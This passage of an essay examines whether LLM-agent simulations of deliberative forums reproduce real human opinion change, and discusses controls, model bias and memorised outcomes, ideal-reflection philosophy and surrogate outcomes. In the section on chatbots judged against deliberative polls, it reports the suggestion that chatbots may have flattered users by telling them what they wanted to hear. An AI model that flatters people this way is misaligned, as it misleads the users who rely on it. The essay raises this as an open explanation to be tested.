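These differences could make a fine-tuned simulator worse at predicting a real forum. Training on DEBATE teaches a model how little strangers change their minds in half an hour, so it might miss shifts as large as those on immigration in America in One Room. But an untuned model that gives in too easily to a chat partner may do the same with an expert. A forum could be easier to simulate than an unmoderated chat in one respect, because a good moderator draws out the quiet members whom agents fail to imitate.

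Researchers could test these possibilities with existing records. For example, the online poll in which Goyal and colleagues scored people's statements also recorded participants' opinions before and after the discussions. Researchers could simulate each participant with an agent and make the same person-by-person comparison for discussions that did have briefings and experts.

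## When a simulation matches a forum, is discussion the cause?

When a simulated panel reaches the same result as a real forum, discussion is often not the cause. The model may have memorized the real result, it may already have been biased toward it, or the match may be luck. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time, such as hiding the other agents' messages or renaming the subject. Most of these controls come from studies where the simulation failed to match people, but they still show what changed the agents' opinions.

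### Hiding the other agents

In a sealed monologue, each agent argues for the usual number of rounds but sees only its own earlier turns, so its peers can't cause any change of opinion. Jang and colleagues ran this control on their Korean policy questions, with groups of six agents that started evenly split. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in the debates, and 39% to 44% did in the monologues. In five of the six models, the average final split was also nearly the same in both versions, with a 90% confidence interval for the difference of less than half an agent either way.

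These averages understate the effect of peers. On several questions, nearly all six agents ended on one side in both versions, so peers had little room to change the outcome. GPT-6-sol's personas were divided on only one question, whether to protect the environment through tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. On that question, a group's debate differed from its monologue by 1.2 agents more than two runs of the monologue differed from each other. Across all questions, this excess was 0.2 to 0.6 agents, so peers affected where individual groups ended up.

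The same control makes it harder to attribute the opinion change in the Shin-Kori simulation to persuasion. GPT-6-luna's support for resuming construction fell by 18 points during the debate, but it fell by 20 points in the monologues. For four of the six models, the monologues ended closer to the real panel than the debates did.

Agents running on the same model can generate the same arguments, so an agent that states its case three times in a monologue may produce much of what its peers would have said. The monologue control therefore shows that peers weren't needed for the result, but arguments may still have mattered.

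Shao hid peers' messages in the card puzzle, with very different results in the two modes:

| | Agreed on the right answer (% of groups) | Agreed on a wrong answer (%) | Full consensus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, peers hidden | 26.3 | 4.7 | 31.0 |
| Chat mode, peers visible | 55.0 | 32.0 | 87.0 |
| Reasoning mode, peers hidden | 91.0 | 0 | 91.0 |
| Reasoning mode, peers visible | 88.3 | 11.7 | 100.0 |

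Discussion clearly caused most of the agreement in chat mode, and it spread wrong answers as well as right ones. In reasoning mode, most agents solved the puzzle separately and had little left to discuss.

By Shao's original scoring rule, 24% of the human groups reached consensus. The run closest to that figure is the one in chat mode with peers hidden, so anyone who looked only at the rate of agreement would have chosen a run without any discussion as the best simulation of a discussion. (The fairer scoring rules put the human rate above 50%, and then this run agrees too little.)

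Interaction may matter more for how widely opinions vary than for the average opinion. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 25 agents discussed four political topics for ten rounds, using three small models, and the same agents were also run alone. The variance of opinion fell by 44% among the solo agents and by 70% to 86% in the groups, depending on who could read whom. On average, slightly more than half of the variance that the groups lost would have disappeared even without any contact.

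Nearly all the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt included an instruction on how strongly each agent should word its view, so dropping that instruction may account for part of the loss.

### Asking again, and reminding agents of their side

Agents can also change their answers just because they are asked again. When Jang and colleagues repeated the survey without letting the agents speak, 16% of answers changed (5% to 30% depending on the model). The agents are not obviously less consistent than people, since the Americans whom Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed changed about 19% of their answers over two weeks. The agents' changes also largely canceled out, so the groups stayed close to their even split. The groups moved decisively to one side only when agents spoke, whether to each other or just to themselves.

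Adding one line to the first prompt, telling the agent which side it supported, stopped most of this movement. When the line restated the agent's own survey answer, the share of GPT-6-sol agents who changed sides fell from 48% to zero. In the other models, the share fell from 40–49% to 1–15%.

Jang and colleagues then investigated why the agents kept their positions, using a version in which GPT-6-sol agents argued their assigned side in an opening statement. They hid parts of the transcript when the agents answered the final survey. Hiding the turns of a peer on the same side changed nothing, but hiding an agent's own turns brought movement back to 47%. The agents seem to have kept their positions because they could reread their own words. The experiment can't show whether they were being consistent, had talked themselves into the position or were treating it as an instruction.

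*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found similar steadiness in models without personas. When the models debated 50 opinion questions with everyone's initial answers in view, over 90% of their final answers were unchanged. The arguments still had some effect. After a peer pushed back, one model usually moved from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" when rating its own earlier reasoning, and it agreed less than it did after neutral filler text of the same length.

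A builder can therefore increase or decrease opinion change with one sentence of instruction to the agents. This makes matching a small average shift a weak test of a simulator, because agents that only repeat their assigned side will match a human panel whose opinions hardly changed.

Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem. Two language-model judges scored debates between Jang and colleagues' agents from 0 to 2 on respect for others. The average was 1.95 when no agent changed sides and 1.25 when about half did.

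Some automatic measures have a similar weakness. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, define responsiveness as change caused by other participants' arguments, but they measure it by whether an agent moves closer to the rest of its group. Agents that drifted separately toward the same view would often count as responsive. The score fell sharply when the researchers told agents to ignore one another, but none of their tests covered separate drift.

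### Who seems to be speaking

To isolate the effect of a speaker's identity, Jang and colleagues gave the Shin-Kori agents an argument against their current position and changed only the label on it. These are the percentages of agents who switched sides:

| | Another participant | Expert | No source | Agent's own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1 | 33.5 | 74.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6-luna | 57.0 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
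| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5 | 41.6 | 43.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 36.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 11.2 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 84.9 |

The label "your last turn" implies that the agent has already changed its mind, and most agents answered accordingly. In every model, fewer agents changed their answers when an argument came from another participant than when it had no source. Some of these changes may not be due to persuasion, because re-asking the policy questions changed a similar share of answers in most models.

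*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also found that models weigh identical text differently depending on whether they see it as their own or another agent's. But peers' messages can still have a real effect. Agents interrupted just after reading them often already gave the answer they would reach after the debate. Neutral filler did not have this effect.

People also weigh arguments by who makes them, but nobody has run the label test on people, so we don't know whether they would discount peers' arguments in the same way. The discount does suggest that a simulated panel's result depends on how the program labels each speaker, which few builders would think to test.

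### Memory of the answer

Jang and colleagues gave the plant a fictional name to test whether knowing the real outcome affected the agents. The fictional name didn't bring the simulations closer to the panel, but in four of the six models it lowered the share in favor of resuming by 14 to 26 points before the agents had read anything. GPT-6-luna's starting share fell from 69.5% to 43.2%, and its final share fell by the same amount, from 45.0% to 18.7%.

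The plant's real name evidently raised support for the side that won. The researchers also removed the date and some place names, so the models may have memorized the outcome or drawn on other training text about Korean reactors. Either way, GPT-6-luna would have done even worse on a plant that wasn't in its training data.

Shao's reworded puzzle kept the logic but replaced the familiar letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle. In reasoning mode, 99% of groups still reached full consensus. But the share agreeing on the right answer fell from 84% to 25%, and the share agreeing on a wrong one rose from 12% to 74%. Familiarity with the original puzzle therefore probably explains much of the mode's accuracy on it, but not the mode's tendency to agree.

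The new wording was less natural and may have made the puzzle harder, and the human groups never tried it. Shao also did not hide peers' messages in this version, so the agents might have made the same mistake separately, or some might have led the others into it.

### What the briefing does

Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing from America in One Room with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Average hostility toward the other party then fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the real briefing, hostility had risen by 0.50 points in GPT-5.1 and fallen by 1.36 in Gemini.

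Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, and the control supports this. It also shows that a survey with no text before it is a poor baseline. Compared with irrelevant text, the political briefing raised hostility by 1.25 points in GPT-5.1 and lowered it by 0.61 in Gemini. More than half of Gemini's apparent response to the briefing may have nothing to do with politics. These figures use the original average, with the fifth statement uncorrected. Wali and Tayyab did not measure how much the answers would vary if they repeated the same prompt.

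The same briefing also moved each model's personas in opposite directions depending on whether the question named their own party or the other one. In another test, Wali and Tayyab swapped the party label and kept the persona's other 12 characteristics the same. This changed the shift by 0.38 points for personas with an otherwise Democratic profile and by 0.13 points for those with an otherwise Republican one. The agents clearly responded to party cues as well as to the briefing, but people might do the same.

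A cleaner comparison gives people and agents the same text and nothing else. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) did this by pairing each of 391 people with an agent that read the same three Reddit comments. The people moved only slightly, toward more balanced positions.

### Drift toward the model's own view

When agents change their views without being influenced by their peers, the most likely cause is the model's own bias. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, using models that are now very old. In their simulations, Republican and Democratic agents debated alongside a default agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The default agent kept its position, and the partisans moved toward that position even when the default agent was absent. Republicans debating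 other Republicans also became more moderate.

The researchers then fine-tuned one model on 2,000 answers it had written in the voice of a partisan. Agents with unchanged personas shifted toward the model's new leaning. This is the strongest part of the evidence because only the model had changed.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also treat the simulated Republicans' moderation as unrealistic, because people are known to grow more extreme in like-minded groups. This argument is weaker for forums, since Luskin and colleagues found no general tendency toward extremes in deliberative polls.

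Drift has persisted in newer models. Jang and colleagues started some groups with all six agents on one side, some with all six on the other, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's groups ended in similar positions regardless of how they started. In one set of GPT-6-luna groups, all six agents started out preferring school curriculum reform to more support for childcare and ended up preferring childcare support. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also found that groups running on some model families moved outside the range of their members' starting opinions, which cannot happen under DeGroot's averaging formula.

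The model's leaning doesn't explain everything, though. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), a formula without social influence often predicted agents' opinions well, but the best-fitting formulas gave some weight to an agent's neighbors. *The Deliberative Illusion* found that final majorities matched the model's direct answers in 59% to 76% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

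A model that tends to drift in one direction can match a real result by accident. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican agents gradually moved toward neutral positions while Democratic agents stayed where they were. A simulator that always drifted left would match the direction of the America in One Room shift on immigration but miss the rightward shift on the economy. Polls in which opinion moved left on some issues and right on others are therefore much better tests than polls in which it moved only one way.

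### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Discussion can also change what agents take into account in ways that don't show up in their final votes. *The Deliberative Illusion* tracked this by splitting the background to 1,754 ethical and news questions into facts and marking as critical those that could affect the answer. Each agent received some of the facts and a side to argue. After three rounds, about 22% to 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's latest statement, depending on the model and the set-up.

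Interaction caused most of the loss of critical facts, at least in GPT-4.1, the model that lost the most. On the news questions, its agents lost 19% of these facts when they worked alone for three rounds and 68% when they could all read what the others wrote. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts.

The measure counts only what agents mention, so an agent might still be using a fact it no longer repeats. The measure also has no human baseline, and people don't restate every relevant fact in their closing remarks. Shao points out that human groups also tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows.

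The loss of evidence still seems to matter. In cases that a single model judged correctly with the full background, groups of agents ended with the wrong judgment 19% of the time. A simulated citizens' assembly should explain its recommendations in its report, so losing the evidence would be a serious failure even if the recommendations matched the real ones.

### Does a forecaster need to work as people do?

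Someone who only wants to predict how a forum will vote doesn't necessarily need these controls. If a simulator had correctly predicted 30 polls on local transport, and memory could not explain its success, it would be reasonable to trust its predictions on similar questions even if its agents had never responded to each other. No simulator has such a record yet. The controls could still save money by showing whether the simulator predicts equally well without the debate, in which case there would be no need to run it.

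A match with known forums is not enough when the simulation has to go beyond them. With Shao's reasoning mode, most groups solved the familiar puzzle, but most agreed on a wrong answer once the cards had new names. The earlier successes gave no sign of this failure. A match produced by the model's leaning carries the same risk, because it lasts only as long as people's conclusions happen to agree with that leaning.

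The reply is also weak when the discussion itself is the subject of study. Suppose a city wants to know whether to seat opponents together or apart, which can affect how much people change their minds. A simulator whose groups end in the same place however they start would show no effect from seating, whether or not seating affects real people. The same problem arises when testing a moderator's interventions or a different order of speakers.

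When simulated agents deliberate for longer than any human group has, there are no human results to compare the extra rounds with. The only reason to trust those rounds would be evidence that the agents change their minds for the same reasons people do.

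## Should a model of ideal reflection match a real forum at all?

A perfect copy of a real forum would reproduce its faults as well as its reasoning. Participants get tired, some know much more than others, and discussions run out of time, as many members of the Shin-Kori panel found. A simulation of idealized reflection should leave out these faults, so it should at least sometimes reach different conclusions from a real forum.

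A mismatch between a simulation and a real forum is hard to interpret. The simulator may have made an error. The forum may have failed by its own standards, for instance by giving its members a false figure. Or the forum may have gone as well as a forum can, and the simulation may show what its members would have concluded with more time and knowledge. Researchers who always blame the simulator will train it to copy human mistakes, but if they always assume it shows better reflection, they can excuse any failure as an improvement.

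### One mismatch, three explanations

Suppose a coastal town is losing land to the sea and has to choose between building a wall and paying 200 households to move inland. A deliberative poll of 300 residents ends with 42% in favor of paying the households to move. Researchers then simulate the same residents with much more briefing material and many more rounds of discussion, and 63% of the agents favor the payments.

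Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the town repeated the poll with a second panel of 300, the two results would usually differ by no more than about eight points from sampling error alone. Group members also influence one another, which would widen that range, but probably not to 21 points.

Researchers could check whether the simulator is wrong by first running it under the forum's conditions, with the same briefing, expert answers and amount of discussion. It should then come close to 42%. If it still gives 60%, it does not represent these residents, and there is little reason to trust it when it simulates a longer discussion.

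Researchers could also change the facts in the briefing. If it stated that a wall would be cheap and last two centuries, support for moving people should fall. If support still ended up near 63%, the agents would probably be following the model's own leaning. Changing the agents' starting opinions is a less decisive test, because ideal reflection might also lead people to the same conclusion wherever they started.

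Suppose recordings of the forum show that an expert told every group that moving the households would cost $90 million, when the correct figure was $60 million. The best way to test whether this error mattered is to give a new human panel the correct figure. If 54% of its members favor moving the households, the error probably explains a good part of the gap, though sampling error makes the exact share uncertain.

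The remaining nine points might be a real improvement. Perhaps the agents argued that the wall would need rebuilding every 30 years, which nobody at the forum mentioned. Researchers could give a random half of another panel this argument and the best replies to it, and give the other half a neutral text of the same length. If only the first half moved toward the simulated conclusion, the agents would probably have found an argument that people accept once they have time to consider it. The researchers would still have to check the claim about rebuilding, because a persuasive text can lead people to a false conclusion.

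But the agents might accept the same facts as the residents and still give less weight to people's attachment to their homes. Further study of the coastline or the costs would not show whether that is an error or an improvement. The answer depends on whose judgment should count and under what conditions, which political theorists and philosophers dispute.

### What authority does a forum's conclusion have?

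Fishkin argues that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think under good conditions. If he is right, a forum is a modest version of idealized reflection, and anyone who prefers a simulation's answer when the two differ has to explain what was wrong with the forum.

The claim holds only if the conditions were good and people changed their minds for good reasons. *Considered Opinions*, an article about a televised British poll, examined how far changes in participants' policy preferences came from learning about policy. Organizers also have to decide what goes into the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make that choice from a completely neutral position. So equally good versions of a forum may produce somewhat different results.

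The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017) that letting deliberative polls or citizens' assemblies make decisions would reduce the democratic legitimacy of the whole political system. She develops the argument in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), objecting that citizens who did not take part would have to defer blindly to those who did, instead of being persuaded themselves. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she also compares the idea that participants are "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people.

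This objection applies even if Fishkin is right about what the public would think, because the public has not actually thought it. The more a forum changes its members' opinions, the less those opinions resemble those of the wider public. A simulation makes the problem worse because it can reach a conclusion without any citizen having gone through the reasoning.

Defenders of forums can reply that millions of people will never study every issue together, so any workable democracy involves some deference. Lafont does accept forums in an advisory role. In passages from the book quoted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she suggests that minorities could use a forum's considered majority opinion to challenge the current majority. She also values forums for including marginalized voices.

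A simulation could have a similar advisory role. Campaigners in the coastal town could publish the agents' argument about rebuilding the wall and let residents judge it, without claiming that 63% of residents "really" favor moving the households. But it is harder to say that a simulation includes marginalized people, because the model supplies their words.

### Estimating informed opinion with statistics

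Political scientists tried to estimate what a better informed public would think long before they could simulate discussions. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). The method compares well informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise similar, then predicts how everyone would answer if they were well informed. A simplified version of the model is

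$$y_i = a + bK_i + \sum_m (c_m + d_m K_i)X_{im} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s opinion, $K_i$ is their political knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and the $X_{im}$ are characteristics such as age and income. The terms $d_m$ let the effect of knowledge vary with these characteristics, and $e_i$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. After fitting the model, the researcher sets $K_i$ to 1 for everyone and averages the predicted opinions.

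For example, suppose half of a town's residents rent and half own their homes. Among renters, 50% of the poorly informed and 70% of the well informed support a new tax. Among owners, the figures are 40% and 30%. If 80% of renters and 40% of owners are poorly informed, support in an ordinary survey is 44%. The estimate for a fully informed town is 50%, the average of 70% for renters and 30% for owners.

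Bartels found that individuals' chances of voting for a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points on average. Much of the difference canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than the model predicted for informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. In a 2003 book, Scott Althaus applied the approach to public opinion more broadly and argued that unevenly distributed knowledge can give some groups' opinions too much weight in surveys.

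The estimates assume that a poorly informed renter who learned more would come to think like a well-informed renter. But people who follow politics may differ in other ways, such as interest in the subject or party loyalty. General knowledge may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gilens (2005), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used surveys and randomized experiments to show that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the budget goes to foreign aid, influence people's political judgments. Measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this effect.

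Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the statistical estimates with deliberative polling results for the same respondents and found them broadly similar. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' preferences, but that changes in opposite directions offset each other, so most overall percentages change only modestly. But on a significant minority of issues, collective opinion shifted substantially.

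Sturgis takes this as some support for both methods, which is reasonable because they work so differently. One extrapolates from people who already know more, and the other informs people. However, two methods that both predict little change on most issues will often agree, so the few issues with large shifts are a better test. Agreement also can't show that either method has found the ideal answer. The statistical method's "fully informed" person knows only as much as the best informed people in the survey.

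The method needs only one survey and some knowledge questions. It is another baseline for simulators to beat, like the simple rule that outperformed every model on the Shin-Kori poll.

### Using deliberative polls to judge chatbots

Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users. They reason that people may disagree about which way opinion should move but still accept a process in which participants hear opposing views and balanced evidence. If chatbots change opinions in much the same way, that is some reason to think their influence is benign.

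The study tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their developers have since replaced them with stronger models. There were 65 proposals across 12 topics, and each of the 4,088 participants rated proposals on one topic. Three quarters of the participants then discussed that topic with a chatbot, while a control group talked to one about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

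The correlation with the polls' average shifts held for the questions from the America in One Room series (p = 0.02) and for those from a poll on AI chatbots (p = 0.01). These p-values suggest the association is not a coincidence, but they don't measure how closely the shifts agree. The control group showed no significant association, which Hewitt and colleagues take as evidence that discussing the topic caused the match. That inference is plausible, but the control group was only a third as large, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there.

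The match did not extend to partisan disagreement. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale (p = 0.02). After the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.71). This comparison was not preregistered, so it is more tentative than the main result.

All three explanations for a mismatch are possible here. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear, which would be a fault in the chatbots. The polls may have narrowed the gap partly through social pressure to be agreeable, though Luskin and colleagues found little sign of such pressure in deliberative polls generally. Or the chatbots may have informed people just as well without nudging them toward the middle. Chatbot users also didn't meet people from the other party, which is an obvious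 cause of the narrowing in real polls. One way to test both this explanation and the flattery one would be to have some chatbots argue the other party's case.

Hewitt and colleagues recognize that a chatbot may sometimes influence people for the better while moving them in the opposite direction from a poll. They therefore advise against training models to maximize agreement with the polls, and recommend investigating each large difference separately. They would be especially suspicious of a difference that benefits the model's developer. The same approach suits simulated deliberators, but investigating differences only helps if there is some way to recognize an improvement.

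### Is there one fully informed point of view?

Ideal-adviser theories offer a definition of improvement. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the relevant facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Richard Brandt (1979) and Peter Railton (1986) developed related theories of what is good for a particular person. Brandt defined it by the desires that would survive full and vivid exposure to the facts, and Railton by what a fully informed version of the person would want the person, as they actually are, to want.

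An example in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) shows the appeal of idealizing people's desires. Someone who would love pineapple has never tasted it and has no desire to. Eating some would be good for them even though they don't want it. If this approach works, a simulated panel improves on a real one when its conclusions are closer to what fully informed versions of the participants would want.

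Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) had earlier argued that the approach is "unworkable" because no one could be fully informed in the required way. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like, and descriptions may not be enough because some things can only be learned through experience. But if the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers traveling the world, it can't then find out what it is like to have known only one village. If it instead forgets each life before starting the next, it makes separate judgments that may conflict.

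The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. First, a person may not care what their ideal adviser wants. Someone who lacks empathy may be unmoved by an adviser who has acquired it, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants them to. Second, an adviser that could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity would have to change its personality so completely that it would have no standpoint of its own from which to prefer either.

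Norlin replies that Rosati does not prove such an adviser impossible, and that the theory could require only as much information as the person can understand. Gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring an adviser that never makes mistakes, and that this requirement would rule out almost any moral theory. In the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to a different part of Rosati's argument, that people may have ideals about who to become that conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu counts those ideals among the person's motives.

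These replies seem to answer the objections to modest improvements. Residents of the coastal town can correct a cost estimate without knowing what every possible life is like. The objections are more serious for a simulation that gives its agents vast knowledge and new capacities, because it is then unclear whether an agent still represents the resident it was based on.

Another objection is that there may be no reason to idealize at all. According to Sobel's 2009 article, the philosopher David Enoch compares idealizing to fixing a watch. Fixing a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to fix the watch. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear why we should prefer their informed desires to their actual ones.

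Sobel answers that information shows people what their options would really be like. Someone running a careful ice-cream test lets tasters clear their palates between flavors, without assuming that one flavor is objectively best. That is a good reason to remove ignorance, but it does not determine how an idealized panel should weigh a family's attachment to its home against public spending.

### Idealizing procedures that disagree

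In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. He argues that there may be many reasonable ways to idealize a person, and no fact that makes one of them correct. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's idealized self read it? Afterward they would regard the change as an insight, while their present self may regard it as brainwashing.

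The order in which someone reads books or meets friends may also affect the values they end up with, even if they eventually have all the same experiences. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a version of him with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with strange machines whose purpose the real Carlsmith can't understand. He has to decide whether this being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

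Carlsmith finds problems with three obvious ways to choose a procedure for ideal reflection. One is to find the procedure that is best regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, but it leaves open how to balance conflicting intuitions. Another is to use the procedure you currently prefer, but you may be torn between several or mistaken about the one you like. The last is to use the procedure your idealized self would choose, which is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

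People who build simulated panels decide how many rounds to run, what the agents read first and which changes of mind count as mistakes. If two defensible procedures give 63% and 45% support for moving the households, neither figure is automatically better.

Carlsmith suggests, in defense of idealization, that the procedures might converge after enough reflection, or that their disagreements might not matter much. None of his plausible idealized selves wants to spend its life eating bricks, for example, so they can still rule out some mistakes. He also suggests treating idealized selves as advisers instead of authorities, which leaves the actual person to choose whom to trust. This seems a sensible way to treat simulations, though it gives up the hope that one of them could simply reveal what people value.

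### Disagreements that reflection may not remove

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the search for a shared idealized goal. They criticize Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition for suggesting that moral disagreements all come from misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They cite a story in Yudkowsky's essay about religious fundamentalists who are close to building a superintelligent AI. The fundamentalists imagine an atheist in their place, and both sides eventually agree not to impose their own morality through the AI. Leibo and colleagues doubt that real disagreements would end this way.

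They follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer in holding that people have the detailed, "thick" morality of their own culture rather than a common core with local additions. Even standards of good argument vary. Many communities, for example, distrust decisions based on long chains of hypothetical reasoning, partly because self-serving assumptions are easy to hide in them. On this view, societies survive because laws, courts and shared norms let people live together despite fundamental disagreements.

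The criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who did not assume that people's extrapolated wishes would agree. But if those wishes agree on very little, the proposal gives little guidance.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that some societies considered slavery appropriate, which poses a difficulty for their own view because it shows that a society's norms can be stable and still be terrible. One way to criticize such norms from within is to ask what people would think if they knew more and listened to those they had excluded. They could accept that kind of criticism without believing that it would eventually lead everyone to the same values.

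If they are right, a simulated panel that reaches consensus on a conflict of values deserves extra suspicion, especially since simulated groups often agree more than the people they copy. In the coastal town, a better result might be for both sides to keep disagreeing about how much people's homes matter but have a compensation plan they can both accept.

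## What does agreement over days show about reflection over years?

A simulated panel that has matched a weekend forum can keep going for another five hundred rounds, and its builder may want to treat the result as what people would conclude after years of thought. The match is evidence about a short horizon (how long, or through how many rounds, a deliberation runs), while the conclusion is about a very long one. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

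1. The simulation matches people over a short horizon.
2. The process that produced the match also governs the later steps.
3. Small errors do not build up.
4. No later argument, and no later change in the deliberators, falls outside what the test covered.

If all four are true, researchers can trust the long-run result. But they can directly check only the short-run match against people, and simulators have mostly failed that check. Besides the Shin-Kori results, Jang and colleagues compared the final positions of GPT-6-sol's groups with national surveys on seven policy questions. On five of them, public support fell outside the range of the groups' final positions, whichever side the agents had started on. The surveys recorded what Koreans thought without deliberating, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the groups' final positions were wrong. But the groups ended on the side that most personas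 had chosen before any debate, which suggests that the model's own leaning determined the outcome.

A later simulator may well match the results of a real forum. Even then, the premise that the same process governs later steps of reflection would need its own evidence. A forum held in several stages could provide some, if a simulator adjusted to the first stage predicted the others. Evidence that long reflection is a different kind of activity would defeat the premise. People in a weekend forum react to a briefing and to strangers, whereas over years they would choose what to read and whom to talk to. Two thirds of the overall shift in opinion in America in One Room had disappeared ten months later. The participants had stopped deliberating by then, so the reversal doesn't show what further deliberation would have done. But a simulator that matched the weekend perfectly would still have predicted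 their opinions the next summer poorly.

The process can change for agents too. Once a transcript is longer than a model can take in, the program has to cut or summarize it, so the agents in round 500 are responding to a shortened transcript that no human group was given.

### How medicine and economics use early results

Medical researchers often can't wait to see whether a treatment saves lives. They measure a surrogate outcome, an early result used in place of a later one that they cannot yet observe, such as whether a tumor shrinks. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard for this. If a treatment makes no difference to the surrogate, it must also make no difference to the true outcome, so that a test of one is a valid test of the other. In practice this requires

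$$\lambda_T\{t;\, S(t),\, x\} = \lambda_T\{t;\, S(t)\}$$

Here $\lambda_T$ is the death rate at time $t$ among patients still alive, $x$ is the treatment, and $S(t)$ is the history of the surrogate up to that time. Once doctors know how a patient's tumor has responded, also knowing which drug the patient took should not help them predict the risk of death. The surrogate must also help predict death, because otherwise an irrelevant measurement could meet the condition.

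A drug that shrinks tumors but has fatal side effects violates the condition, because the side effects change survival without acting through the tumor. Whether a surrogate meets the standard also depends on which treatments are compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the criteria are hard to verify and are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for outcomes with two possible values.

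One of Prentice's examples closely resembles the problem of long reflection. Deaths in the first two years of a trial can stand in for deaths overall only if death rates after those two years don't depend on the treatment. In a simulation, the "treatment" is whether the deliberators are agents or people. By the same criterion, a match over the first weekend can stand in for a match over years only if a human group and a simulated group with the same history so far would go on to change in the same way, which is what the builder of the simulation wants to show.

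Economists have a method for combining several early results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, start with an experiment whose long-term outcome is still unknown and add a second dataset in which it is known. The second dataset gives the surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome $Y$ from the early outcomes $S$ and people's initial characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\, X=x\,]$$

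In a simple randomized experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between people who received the program ($W=1$) and people who did not ($W=0$):

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W=1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W=0\,]$$

Suppose smaller classes raise math scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. If older records show that each extra math point predicts $100 more in yearly earnings and each extra reading point $50, the estimated effect on earnings is $600 a year.

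The estimate depends on two assumptions besides randomization. Surrogacy, which Athey and colleagues take from Prentice, means that the program affects the long-term outcome only in ways the early outcomes capture ($W \perp Y \mid S, X$, where $\perp$ means "is independent of"). Smaller classes would violate it if they affected the long-term outcome by improving social skills that the tests don't measure. Comparability means that early outcomes predict later ones in the same way in both datasets.

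Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and, for the other three sites, the records of who had received training. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller. They could confirm this because they had the real nine-year results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) relied on the same kind of check. In that study, an index fitted to past data soon gave almost the same answer as the revenue a company received over 18 months, while choosing a policy by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the status quo.

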